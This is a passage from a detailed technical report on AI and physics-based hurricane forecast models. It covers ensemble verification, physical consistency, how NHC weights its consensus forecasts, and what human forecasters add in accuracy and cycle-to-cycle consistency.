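Wessel and colleagues make this objection to Zhang and colleagues' study. They argue that a smoothed average and a single physical simulation are different kinds of forecast, and that comparing complete ensembles is fairer. Their own comparison for 2022, with the operational analysis as the truth, produced these results:

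| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records at 72 hours | Heat records above every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles did best on the Brier score, but a fairly simple statistical correction to the raw physics-based ensemble removed much of their advantage over it. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI ensembles did, partly because it predicted too many. Records occurred only 72% as often as its forecasts implied, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2, which was much better calibrated.

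Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They ran a second test on cases where the forecast, rather than the observed weather, exceeded the record, and the physics-based model did better there too. They also tried different thresholds for counting a forecast as a prediction of a record, which should help a model that identifies the right days but is always too mild, but GraphCast still did worse. However, Wessel and colleagues cite recent studies in which single AI forecasts, after the best possible statistical adjustment, contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones.

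The two sets of results are compatible, because a single AI forecast can be too mild in a record heatwave while an AI ensemble gives good probabilities for the same event. The ensemble result covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't show that AI ensembles would also perform better on cold or wind. It may not test the models on unprecedented weather either, because if they were trained on years after 2017, their training data may already have included temperatures above the old records. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a weakness beyond the training data. Zhang's group told Physics World that it is now testing AI ensembles as well.

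For hurricanes, Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, but underestimated peak winds by more. ERA5 makes cyclone winds too weak, and the researchers suspect that its influence persists even after further training on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds. They took wind speeds from the forecast atmosphere, so the wind finding doesn't apply to the separate cyclone output that gives WeatherNext Cyclones its intensity forecasts. Their test included only storms that formed, so it didn't measure false alarms.

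### Physical consistency

A forecast can be close to the truth and still describe an atmosphere that couldn't exist. In a hurricane, for example, the difference in pressure pushes air towards the centre, while the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation push it outwards. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, these forces nearly balance, so the pressure pattern largely determines the winds.

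Sun and colleagues found this balance in ERA5's storms, but not in FourCastNet's forecasts within about 200 km of the storm centre. The full version was no closer to balance than the version trained without strong cyclones, although it predicted the storms' strength far better. The lack of balance therefore didn't explain why only the full version succeeded on Category 5 storms.

Newer models have passed a related but less demanding test. Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether strong winds went with low central pressure, as they should, across the members of each ensemble. After allowing for the models' generally weak winds, they found that WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast matched the relationship in ECMWF's analysis. This is especially encouraging for WeatherNext 2, because its training doesn't directly teach it how wind and pressure vary together.

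Newer AI weather models still fail a test of how small errors grow. In the real atmosphere, a disturbance the size of a cloud can grow within a day or two and spread to larger scales, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Earlier research by Selz and Craig found that AI models lack this butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for several designs, including one similar to GenCast. When the researchers made tiny changes to the starting state, the differences grew slowly and at a rate that didn't depend on their size. With larger changes, the AI models behaved much like physics-based ones.

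The researchers also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 gave useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running the weather backwards ought to be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and small errors grow rapidly when a computer solves the equations in reverse.

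Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the atmosphere. They tested this with four versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the one-hour version, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Shorter steps also make a network reuse its own output more often, which could account for some of the loss. But in simpler experiments with a mathematical model of the atmosphere, more complete training data also made the networks behave more physically and forecast less accurately.

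A forecasting model that fails a physical test may therefore still be suitable for some purposes. Failing to reproduce the butterfly effect may do little harm to a five-day forecast. It would matter much more if the model were used to estimate how far ahead weather is predictable, or how much near-perfect observations would improve forecasts.

### How ECMWF and NOAA introduced their own models

The single-forecast version of ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), became operational on 25 February 2025. ECMWF's archive of AIFS forecasts goes back to February 2024, so outside researchers can check a year of output from before the launch. In its launch announcement, ECMWF (2025) reported that the model outperformed leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including cyclone tracks.

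According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the centre's new version also has layers that keep certain values within physical limits, for example by preventing negative rainfall, and this substantially improved its precipitation forecasts. Such limits rule out impossible values but don't ensure that the wind and pressure in a storm are consistent with each other.

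An ensemble version followed on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF had published the ensemble's training method the year before. In its newsletter, ECMWF reported the ensemble's gains and named its coarser grid as a limitation. In an earlier issue, ECMWF acknowledged that AIFS "still depends on traditional weather forecasting" for its training data and starting conditions.

ECMWF runs both versions of AIFS alongside its physics-based system, so users can still consult the physics-based forecasts where AIFS is weak. This makes it easier to justify launching AIFS with known faults, such as its poor forecasts of hurricane intensity. Operational status shows that ECMWF considers the model useful and will keep running it, but the model may still be unreliable for some purposes.

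NOAA developed AI-GFS, an AI version of its global model, and AI-GEFS, an ensemble. NHC forecasters had both available in 2025. Hogsett and Santos say both show promise for forecasting tracks, but NHC planned further trials in 2026.

Hogsett and Santos's evidence for the ensemble is limited to 18 successive forecasts for one storm, Hurricane Erin in August 2025, all made in less than five days. They compare the mean of the AI ensemble with single runs of the physics-based GFS, so only the AI forecasts benefited from averaging. A stronger test would cover many storms and compare AI-GEFS with the mean of NOAA's physics-based ensemble.

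## Weighting AI and physics-based models in a consensus forecast

Once an AI model has passed its tests, forecasters have to combine its output with the output of other models, which often disagree with it. A consensus forecast uses a formula to do this. Courtney, Pasch and Shimada (2019) reviewed how warning centres forecast the strength of storms and found that consensus methods had brought the greatest improvements. The weights in the formula determine how far a new model can move the combined forecast. They can be equal, as in a simple consensus, or learned from past errors, as in a corrected consensus.

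### When averaging helps

Suppose two models forecast how far north a storm will be in three days. Both are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many storms. The typical sizes of their errors, measured as standard deviations, are s1 and s2. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

If the consensus gives model 1 a weight of w and model 2 the remaining 1 − w, its average squared error is:

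w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

Only the last term depends on the correlation, and the smaller it is, the more the errors cancel. Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

best w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

Take s1 = 70 nautical miles and s2 = 100:

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on model 1 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
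| Error spread with the best weights | 65 | 70 |
| Error spread with equal weights | 69 | 79 |

At the lower correlation, a plain average is slightly better than model 1 alone, and the best weights reduce the error by another 4 miles. At the higher correlation, the best weight for model 2 is zero, and the error of a plain average is 9 miles larger than model 1's.

Model 2 gets a positive weight only if r is less than s1/s2 (0.7 here). A plain average beats model 1 only if r is below about 0.34. If r is above 0.7, the formula gives model 2 a negative weight, which moves the forecast away from model 2's position. This works in theory if r is known exactly, but it is risky when r is estimated.

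Adding a poor model to a consensus can help more than adding a good one if the poor model's errors are less correlated with those of the models already included. Suppose the best available model has an error spread of 70 miles. Adding a model with a spread of 130 miles and an error correlation of 0.2 with the first reduces the consensus spread to 66 miles at the best weights. Adding one with a spread of 75 miles and a correlation of 0.95 does not reduce the spread unless it gets a negative weight, because its errors are nearly the same as the first model's.

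Correlation also limits what a large consensus can achieve. If N models all have the same error spread s, and every pair has the same correlation r, the spread of their average is:

s × √((1 + (N − 1)·r) / N)

If each model's error has a spread of s = 100 and the correlation between any two models' errors is r = 0.5, the average of two models has an error spread of 87 and the average of six has 76. Adding more such models never brings the spread below 71. A seventh model of the same type would therefore help very little, but one with less correlated errors could help much more. This is the main statistical argument for including an AI model in a consensus of physics-based ones.

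The formulas assume unbiased models. Only a bias correction can remove an error that every member shares.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Learned weights often do worse than equal weights on new cases, even though the best possible weights would be at least as good as equal ones. Statisticians call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Part of the explanation is that the best weights are unknown. Forecasters have to estimate them from a limited number of past cases, and some of the differences between models in those cases are luck. With two models, fitting one weight to n independent cases increases the average squared error on new cases by roughly:

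(squared error with the best weight) / n

Each additional fitted weight adds about the same amount to the squared error. A consensus of six models whose weights must add up to one has five weights to fit. Fitting them to 15 independent cases would make the squared error about a third larger, and the typical error about 15% larger, than with the best weights.

Equal weights avoid this cost, though they give up whatever the best weights would have gained. The gain is often small when the models are about equally good:

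| Error spreads | Correlation | With the best weights | With equal weights | Cases needed before learning pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 100 | 0.3 | 64.6 | 69.1 | about 7 |
| 90 and 100 | 0.7 | 86.7 | 87.6 | about 46 |

In the second example, the best weight on the better model is 0.67, but using 0.5 adds only one mile of error. Estimating the weight well enough to remove that extra mile would take about 46 independent cases. NHC's 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts for 2025 were equivalent to perhaps only 13 to 19 independent cases.

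The other part of the explanation is that the models change. A weight learned from the last three seasons reflects how the versions used in those seasons performed. Hogsett and Santos note that the best-performing model often changes from season to season, partly because developers update the models. AI models can change even faster. When DeMaria (2024) tested several of them using NHC's scoring procedure, new versions were appearing almost monthly.

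The same difficulty arises inside an ensemble. In *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, Wang, Allen and Ganguly (2026) compared six ways of improving on the plain ensemble mean. One ranks the members by their past errors and drops the worst fifth. Wang and colleagues caution that upgrades to the forecasting system can make this ranking less reliable, and that it has little physical basis if the members differ only through random changes to the starting state, because one member then outperforms another only by luck.

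### A model with one season of results

GDMI had one season of live results when NHC revised its consensus models for 2026. The formula above shows how little that season settled. The table below treats NHC's simple consensus for 2025, which did not include GDMI, as the second model. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 and uses average errors in place of standard deviations, so the weights are only rough:

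| 2025 comparison | GDMI's error | Simple consensus's error | Best weight on GDMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 72 hours | 66.5 nautical miles | 98.8 nautical miles | 0.85 |
| Atlantic track, 120 hours | 173.1 nautical miles | 189.7 nautical miles | 0.59 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 24 hours | 27.5 nautical miles | 26.8 nautical miles | 0.47 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 120 hours | 16.7 knots | 14.3 knots | 0.35 |

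One weight for all purposes would be a poor compromise, but a separate weight for each ocean, lead time and quantity would be based on very few storms. The weights also depend on the correlation, r, which NHC's error tables don't give. For Atlantic tracks at 72 hours, the best weight on GDMI would be 0.76 if r were 0.3 and 1 if r were 0.7. Anyone with the archived forecasts could calculate r, but an estimate from one season would be uncertain too.

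Longer records make separate weights more practical. *The Hurricane Track Fit Consensus Model for Improving Hurricane Forecasting* (2022) describes HFIT, which fits a different set of weights and bias corrections for each forecast hour. Its inputs are the GFS, the mean of the related US ensemble, ECMWF's physics-based model, the regional model HWRF and NHC's simple track consensus. Using Atlantic forecasts from 2014 to 2021, its developers reported these reductions in track error:

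| Compared with | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GFS | 18.5% | 23% |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 15.6% | 15% |
| Official forecast | 8.1% | 7.5% |

These figures come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. This prevents HFIT from being scored on the same forecasts that determined its weights. But cross-validation can use later seasons to predict earlier ones, which is impossible in live forecasting. The developers also ran HFIT live in 2022 and describe its performance as successful.

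### How HCCA learns its weights

NHC's own corrected consensus, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), has been in use since 2015. It is named after the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, which supported it. HCCA has separate input models for track and intensity and weights them unequally based on a set of training forecasts (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018, *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*).

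HCCA has eleven inputs on NHC's June 2026 list. They are the US, European and British global models, the means of the US and European ensembles, four regional hurricane models, and two statistical models that forecast only intensity. None is an AI weather model. Adding an input takes work because someone has to check that it improves the combined forecast. One of HCCA's former developers, writing as btrabing in *HCCA*, describes rigorous testing of new models before they were added.

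**Training sample.** HCCA's training sample pairs past forecasts from its input models with what the storms did. The sample covers the previous few hurricane seasons, according to *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022). A short sample gives unreliable weights, but a long one includes obsolete versions of the models, so the developers have to balance the two risks. Track forecasts seem to benefit more from a longer sample than intensity forecasts do. By 2018, NHC had automated the training sets and was updating them in real time, according to the *2018 HFIP Annual Review PPAV Team Report* (Zelinsky, DeMaria and colleagues, 2018).

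**Regression coefficients.** HCCA finds its weights by multiple linear regression, which chooses the numbers that would have given the smallest total squared error over the training sample. A regression for the change in a storm's wind speed, for example, has this general form:

predicted change = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

Here x1 and x2 are the changes that the input models predict, b1 and b2 are their coefficients, and a is a constant. Suppose the regression gives a = 2 knots, b1 = 0.7 and b2 = 0.4. If model 1 predicts a rise of 30 knots and model 2 a rise of 10, the result is:

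2 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 27 knots

The plain average would be 20.

**Bias correction.** The constant corrects inputs that are too high or too low by a fixed amount. The coefficients can also correct a model that always underestimates large changes, because they don't have to add up to one. If both models in the example predicted a rise of 40 knots, the regression would predict 46. Unlike a plain average, HCCA can therefore go outside the range of its members. This seems to help with rapid intensification, when most models' forecasts are too weak. But it is dangerous if the bias came from an old version of a model and the developers have since fixed it.

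**Missing members.** The regression fits each coefficient on the assumption that the other inputs are present. If model 2's prediction were missing in the example, dropping its term would lower the forecast from 27 knots to 23, even if that prediction would have been ordinary. A corrected consensus therefore needs either a separate set of coefficients for each combination of available inputs or a way to estimate the missing inputs. A simple consensus averages whatever inputs are available. NHC's list gives a minimum of two members for its main simple consensuses but no such rule for HCCA.

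Simon and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model and the mean of the US ensemble had the largest average track coefficients in 2015. They also reran HCCA for 2011 to 2015 to measure how much its skill depended on each input. ECMWF's model contributed most to track forecasts in both oceans, while HWRF and the US Navy's regional model mattered most for intensity.

The rerun is the more informative of these tests because a model's coefficient depends on the other models as well as on its own quality. If two good models make nearly the same errors, the regression may give one a large coefficient and the other almost none, and a few new storms could reverse which one gets the larger coefficient.

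HCCA was competitive from the start, with the most accurate Atlantic track forecasts up to 48 hours in 2015. According to Penny, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *A Description of the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Corrected Consensus Approach*, it did equally well on eastern North Pacific tracks in 2016. Forecasters evidently found it useful, since about a third of NHC's written discussions of Atlantic storms in 2018 mentioned it. But Simon and Penny (2017), in *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*, note that its performance relative to an equally weighted consensus can vary from forecast to forecast.

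### Other weighted consensus models

The Florida State Super Ensemble (FSSE) is an older corrected consensus. Penny and colleagues describe its method as similar to HCCA's, but NHC designed HCCA around its own needs and choice of input models.

NNIC, the Neural Network Intensity Consensus, replaces the linear regression with a small neural network. Its inputs are intensity forecasts from four models (HWRF, the GFS and two statistical models) and five measures of the storm and its surroundings, such as vertical wind shear, the change in wind with height. DeMaria and colleagues call it NHC's first attempt to forecast changes in intensity with machine learning. The network can learn to give a model more weight in some conditions than in others, whereas a linear regression applies the same coefficients every time. Its three layers adjust the output of the four models but don't simulate or predict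 the atmosphere, so NNIC is not an AI weather model.

IVDR uses a much simpler rule, counting each of five regional hurricane models twice and each of three other models once. With all eight present, each regional model has a weight of 2/13, or 15%, and each of the others 1/13, or 8%. These weights reflect a general judgment that regional models are better at intensity, rather than a precise estimate, so a small error in the training data can't change them.

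The 2025 results that Cangialosi and colleagues published make it possible to compare three learned consensuses with the equally weighted one. Each cell below shows how much larger (+) or smaller (−) the learned model's average error was at 24, 72 and 120 hours:

| | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCCA | −14% / −12% / −14% | −2% / −11% / −5% | −4% / +1% / 0% | −16% / −6% / −1% |
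| FSSE | −3% / −3% / +21% | 0% / −12% / 0% | −6% / −6% / +2% | −8% / −2% / +41% |
| NNIC | none | none | −4% / −9% / +2% | −3% / −9% / +33% |

The learned models mostly did better up to 72 hours, but at 120 hours FSSE and NNIC sometimes did much worse, while HCCA avoided large losses. Weaker results at 120 hours are to be expected, because few storms last long enough to provide five-day training cases, which makes the weights harder to estimate. The table covers only one season, though. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the simple consensus was slightly better than HCCA and FSSE for Atlantic tracks at the longer lead times.

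The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the learned and simple models have different members. NHC has a cleaner control for NNIC, called NNIB, which is the plain average of the same four models. If NNIC beats NNIB, the improvement must come from the network and its information about the storm's surroundings.

### The consensus models of 2026

At the end of March 2026, NHC said it would evaluate the make-up of its consensus models before the season. In April, the *Weekly Report* (2026) from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, gave GDMI's performance in 2025 as the reason for including it. The report said this performance had motivated CIRA's work with NHC to reformulate both the simple consensus models and HCCA.

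By 1 June, only part of that work appeared in the National Hurricane Center's list:

| Consensus | Forecasts | Members | GDMI's weight if all are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVCN | Track | 6 | 1/6 (17%) |
| IVCN | Intensity | 8 | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| RVCN | Extent of strong winds | 7 | 1/7 (14%), if all count equally |
| IVDR | Intensity | 8, of which five count double | Not included |
| HCCA | Track and intensity | 11, with learned weights | Not included |
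| NNIC | Intensity | 4, plus storm conditions | Not included |

NHC's list gives no reason for the difference, which probably comes largely from the need for training data. A simple consensus can add a new member immediately, but HCCA needs the member's past forecasts, and GDMI had only one season of them, with the first storms missing. NHC could fill the gap by rerunning GDMI on older storms. But if the reruns are more accurate than live forecasts, because they start from better data or never arrive late, the regression will give GDMI too much weight.

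A simple consensus weights its members equally, so the choice of members determines how much weight each type of model gets. Five of IVCN's eight members are regional hurricane models, so they have 62.5% of the weight. TVCN's six members are not fully independent. The US Navy's regional model takes its starting state from the GFS, whose ensemble mean is another member. GDMI starts from ECMWF's analysis, as does ECMWF's physics-based model. When two members share an analysis, a plain average counts a mistake in it twice.

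A member's weight also changes when others are missing. GDMI counts for a sixth of TVCN if all six members are present, for half if only one other model has arrived, and for nothing if GDMI is late. Suppose five members put a storm at the same place and GDMI puts it 180 miles farther east. The consensus is then 30 miles east of the five. If GDMI misses the next cycle, the consensus moves 30 miles west even though no model has changed its forecast. Reliable delivery of GDMI therefore matters to the consensus as well as to forecasters who look at GDMI directly.

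NHC's scores for the new mixtures won't be available until its report on the 2026 season. HCCA had the most accurate intensity forecasts in James Franklin's early figures, but it contained no AI weather model as of June, and those figures don't show how much one might have improved its forecasts.

### Combining whole ensembles

A consensus usually averages single forecasts or ensemble means. NOAA's Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS) instead pools the individual members of two ensembles, 31 from the physics-based GEFS and 31 from its AI counterpart, AI-GEFS, for a total of 62. NOAA (2025) says it knew of no other operational centre that had tried this.

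Pooling keeps disagreements that averaging would hide. If the two ensembles have the same number of members and the same spread around their own means, the pooled spread is:

√(spread² + (distance between the two means / 2)²)

Suppose each ensemble's members typically lie 60 miles from their mean along one direction, and the two means are 100 miles apart. The pooled ensemble has a spread of √(60² + 50²), or 78 miles. The forecaster can see from the extra 18 miles that the two methods disagree. If each ensemble alone was overconfident, the wider spread is also more realistic.

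In NOAA's tests, HGEFS beat both of the ensembles it combines on several measures, including ensemble-mean error, the continuous ranked probability score and the match between spread and error. NOAA first said that this held for all major atmospheric fields. In the December 2025 launch announcement, as given in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), it more cautiously claimed this for "most major verification metrics".

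For hurricanes, HGEFS improved track forecasts appreciably but made intensity forecasts worse. A likely reason is that AI models on coarse grids tend to make storms too weak. If half the members are 20 knots too weak on average and the other half have no bias, the pooled mean is 10 knots too weak. Differences in how the two kinds of model work can't cancel this error, so a forecaster needs to correct the bias before pooling or leave the biased members out of the intensity forecast.

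NOAA's descriptions of the AI ensemble's skill also differ. In the launch announcement, NOAA calls it comparable to that of the physics-based ensemble, the GEFS. NCEP, the NOAA centre that runs both, says on its verification page that the AI ensemble extends useful forecasts by an additional day. Even with comparable skill, the AI ensemble would be attractive to include in a consensus because it needs only 9% of the computing resources the GEFS uses. But the two aren't fully independent, because developers adjusted the AI model using NOAA's analyses and start it from the GEFS.

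Pooling ensembles weights each one by its number of members. HGEFS has 31 AI members and 31 physics-based members, so the two have equal influence. Pooling DeepMind's 1,000 forecasts from 2026 with the 31 from the GEFS would give the AI model 97% of the weight only because its forecasts take little compute to produce. To prevent this, forecasters can give each ensemble a fixed share of the weight and divide it among its members.

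ECMWF runs its AI and physics-based systems side by side, which leaves each user to choose the weights but makes it easy to see where the two disagree.

Another approach is to remove outlying members before averaging. Wang and colleagues tested this on the physics-based ensembles of NOAA, the Met Office and ECMWF, using 138 storms from 2016 to 2024 that reached Category 4 or 5. Their dynamic trimming method scores each member by its distance from the centre of the ensemble, with extra weight on days three to six, then drops the furthest fifth and averages the rest. Compared with the mean of all members, it reduced track errors by 8.0% at short range, 13.4% at medium range and 16.1% at long range.

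Dynamic trimming needs no record of past performance, so upgrading the model can't make its ranking out of date. In preliminary tests, dropping members also worked better than giving them smaller weights. A more flexible method using decision trees to learn corrections from past forecasts gave the largest improvement at medium range, but it increased errors by 12.8% at short range, where it overcorrected forecasts that were already good.

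The trimming result doesn't necessarily apply to a consensus of different models. An isolated track within one ensemble is often just a chance error, but in a consensus of one AI model and five physics-based ones, the isolated forecast may come from the AI model, the only member that works differently. When DeepMind's forecast for Isaias differed from those of the conventional models, a rule that dropped the outlier could have removed the best forecast.

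### How much GDMI should count

GDMI was so much more accurate on Atlantic tracks in 2025 that a weight of one sixth looks low. The table below gives estimates of how various weights would have affected the 72-hour forecasts. The estimates again use average errors in place of standard deviations. They also assume that the other five members together would have been as accurate as the simple consensus of 2025, which had an error of 98.8 nautical miles. GDMI's error was 66.5 nautical miles.

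| Correlation | GDMI counts for 1/6 | GDMI counts for 2/7 (double weight) | GDMI counts for 1/2 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 62 (weight 0.76) |
| 0.5 | 88 | 82 | 72 | 65 (weight 0.85) |
| 0.7 | 90 | 85 | 76 | 66.5 (weight 1) |

Adding GDMI as one member of six would have reduced the consensus's error by roughly 9 to 13%, but the error would still have been about 20 miles larger than GDMI's alone. Giving GDMI double weight would have reduced the error further at every correlation shown. If 2025 was a fair guide, there is a strong case for giving GDMI more than an equal share of the weight for Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead.

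It may have been too favourable a guide, because GDMI attracted attention by coming out ahead of many other models, and the leader of any single season has usually had some luck. Its advantage should shrink somewhat in later seasons. Its lead in 2026 probably came mostly from Pacific storms, so that lead is weak evidence that luck didn't help GDMI in the Atlantic.

Keeping substantial weight on the physics-based models also limits the damage when GDMI fails, if their weaknesses are different. A consensus that gives GDMI 85% of the weight will fail almost every time GDMI does, and the most important cases may be unlike anything in GDMI's training data. The best weights in the table minimise the average squared error over the 2025 season, so they don't reflect kinds of failure that didn't occur that year.

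This argument justifies keeping models whose errors differ, but not giving them all equal weight. If two physics-based models share a starting state and make nearly the same mistakes, counting both in full gives those mistakes more influence without adding much protection. The correlations between models' errors therefore matter as much as their average errors in deciding which models to keep.

A compromise is to start from equal weights and move part of the way towards the learned ones:

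weight = (1 − λ) × equal weight + λ × learned weight

The number λ would be close to 0 for a model with little history and would rise as results accumulate. With an equal weight of 1/6, a learned weight of 0.85 and λ = 0.25, GDMI's weight would be about a third. This method, called shrinkage, biases the weights somewhat towards equality but keeps them from swinging with every new storm. IVDR's double weights have a similar effect, although NHC set them by rule.

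NHC could test these options with little extra work, because it can calculate each consensus from forecasts it already archives. It could choose several sets of weights before a season, so that none is fitted to that season's results, and then score them all on the same storms afterwards.

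## What the human forecaster adds to the models

NHC's forecasters see GDMI, the consensus models and all the other guidance before they write the official forecast. They could copy the best of it, so their work is worth doing only if it improves on the guidance in some way. Accuracy is the easiest improvement to check, because the official forecast can be scored like any model.

### Accuracy against the best guidance

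The skill formula measures the forecaster's contribution if a piece of guidance takes the place of the baseline. The table does this for 2025, using GDMI and then HCCA, NHC's corrected consensus. Each cell gives the result at 24, 72 and 120 hours, and a minus sign means that the official forecast was worse than the guidance:

| | Against GDMI | Against HCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track | −18% / −22% / +3% | +1% / +7% / −4% |
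| Eastern Pacific track | +1% / −16% / −28% | −4% / +8% / +8% |
| Atlantic intensity | +1% / 0% / +7% | −1% / +18% / +4% |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | +8% / +19% / +15% | −10% / +7% / −1% |

The official forecast did better than HCCA more often than not. It was clearly worse than GDMI on track but clearly better on eastern Pacific intensity.

These results seem to conflict with NHC's public statements. NHC states on a page updated on 1 June 2026 that its official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model. Hogsett similarly called the official forecast "the most skillful and consistent" in his National Weather Service interview. But for 2025, GDMI had the smaller track error in 13 of 16 comparisons, which covered two oceans at eight lead times each. The claim holds up much better for intensity, where the official forecast had the smaller error in 12 comparisons,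 GDMI in three, and they tied in one.

Cangialosi and colleagues rank GDMI among the individual models in their report, so NHC can't defend the claim by saying that GDMI isn't one because it is the mean of 50 forecasts.

The 2026 season has not supported the claim either. GDMI had the most accurate track forecasts in Franklin's September figures, and Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October. Little of that evidence comes from the Atlantic, which had ten named storms and only one hurricane all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

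### What a longer average can rescue

Hogsett based his claim on "multiple storms and forecasts", and results from several seasons support it. From 2023 to 2025, ECMWF's physics-based model was the best individual model for Atlantic tracks, but its skill was about five percentage points below the official forecast's at most lead times. Three seasons include enough storms that such a steady lead is unlikely to be luck.

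The longer average leaves out GDMI, which has no live forecasts from 2023 or 2024. It therefore supports only the claim that the official forecast beat every individual model with a three-year record. A reader deciding in 2026 whether to look at GDMI needs to know how the official forecast compares with GDMI itself. By the time GDMI has three seasons of forecasts, Google DeepMind may have replaced the model several times.

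Outperforming individual models is also a weak test. Over the same three years, the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the leading consensus models, which combine model forecasts by formula, without a forecaster. In the eastern Pacific, HCCA and another corrected consensus were slightly better than the official forecasts at a few lead times. On average, human judgment added almost nothing to track accuracy beyond what averaging the models achieved.

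The forecasters' contribution looked much larger in 2025, when the official forecast's 72-hour Atlantic error was 18% smaller than the simple consensus's. But the forecasters could see GDMI that year, and the consensus didn't include it. If the correlation is 0.5, the rough estimates above give a consensus that counts GDMI twice almost the same 72-hour error as the official forecast. A fixed rule might therefore have done as well as the forecasters. But choosing that rule before the season would have meant trusting a model with no live record, which the forecasters gradually did. The simple consensus now includes GDMI, so the 2026 scores will be a stricter test of what the forecasters add.

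The evidence that forecasters improve on the models is stronger for the harder parts of the job. Forecasters have been better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, and from 2023 to 2025 their forecasts of how far strong winds extend had more skill than the consensus for all three wind speeds that NHC forecasts. For Isaias, too, Brennan told reporters that the official intensity forecasts were 20 to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). He also said that DeepMind's model had done poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, so a forecaster might catch errors even in track forecasts, where the model is strongest.

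### Consistency from cycle to cycle

NHC predicts where a storm will be at a given time, such as Friday morning, and revises that prediction every six hours until then. Consistency measures how far the predicted position for the same time moves from one forecast to the next. A smaller average distance means a more consistent forecaster.

Suppose a hurricane eventually comes ashore at a certain town. The table shows how far east (+) or west (−) of the town five successive forecasts put the landfall, in miles:

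| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average error | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | +60 | −20 | +50 | −10 | +20 | 32 | 60 |
| Forecaster | +70 | +55 | +45 | +30 | +20 | 44 | 12.5 |

The model is more accurate, but it moves the landfall nearly five times as far from one cycle to the next.

If the town orders an evacuation whenever the forecast landfall is within 40 miles, following the model would mean ordering one at the second forecast, cancelling it at the third and ordering it again at the fourth. Following the forecaster would mean a single order, at the fourth. People who have evacuated and been called back are less likely to leave a second time, and hospitals can't move patients back and forth every six hours. But a town that acted on the model's second forecast and ignored the third would have had 12 more hours to get people out.

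Those hours matter because there is little time to evacuate. NHC issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds and a warning about 36 hours before, and a large evacuation has to be well under way when the winds arrive.

Consistency is not a useful measure on its own, since a forecaster who never changed a forecast would score perfectly. NHC therefore plots it against track error. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecast at around four and five days ahead was more accurate and more consistent than HCCA and the US, European and British global models in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The simple consensus was about as accurate as the official forecast in the Atlantic, and as accurate or slightly better in the eastern Pacific, but it was less consistent in both. This is the best published evidence that forecasters add something that a simple average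 of the models doesn't.

GDMI is missing from these plots too. Brennan told KSL that the AI models had been more consistent from run to run than the physics-based ones during Isaias, and an average of 50 forecasts should change less between runs than a single forecast, because chance differences between the members largely cancel. Neither point shows whether GDMI is steadier than the official forecast, but NHC could find out from its archived forecasts.

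### Hurricane Lowell

Lowell was one of four tropical systems that affected Hawaii within a month in 2026, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026). None made landfall. But in the 72 hours before Lowell's closest approach, its expected track shifted a long way east, putting the westernmost islands, Kauai and Niihau, at risk of a direct hit.

Local 10 published Franklin's analysis of how the forecasts handled the shift. GDMI had a much lower average track error than NHC over the whole storm. Franklin then plotted the successive forecasts for particular moments, starting five days before the closest approach. GDMI's forecasts jumped erratically before they settled on the eastward trend, while NHC's moved east in small steps. In Franklin's view, NHC's official forecast converged on the track sooner than GDMI's did, and its timing was steadier.

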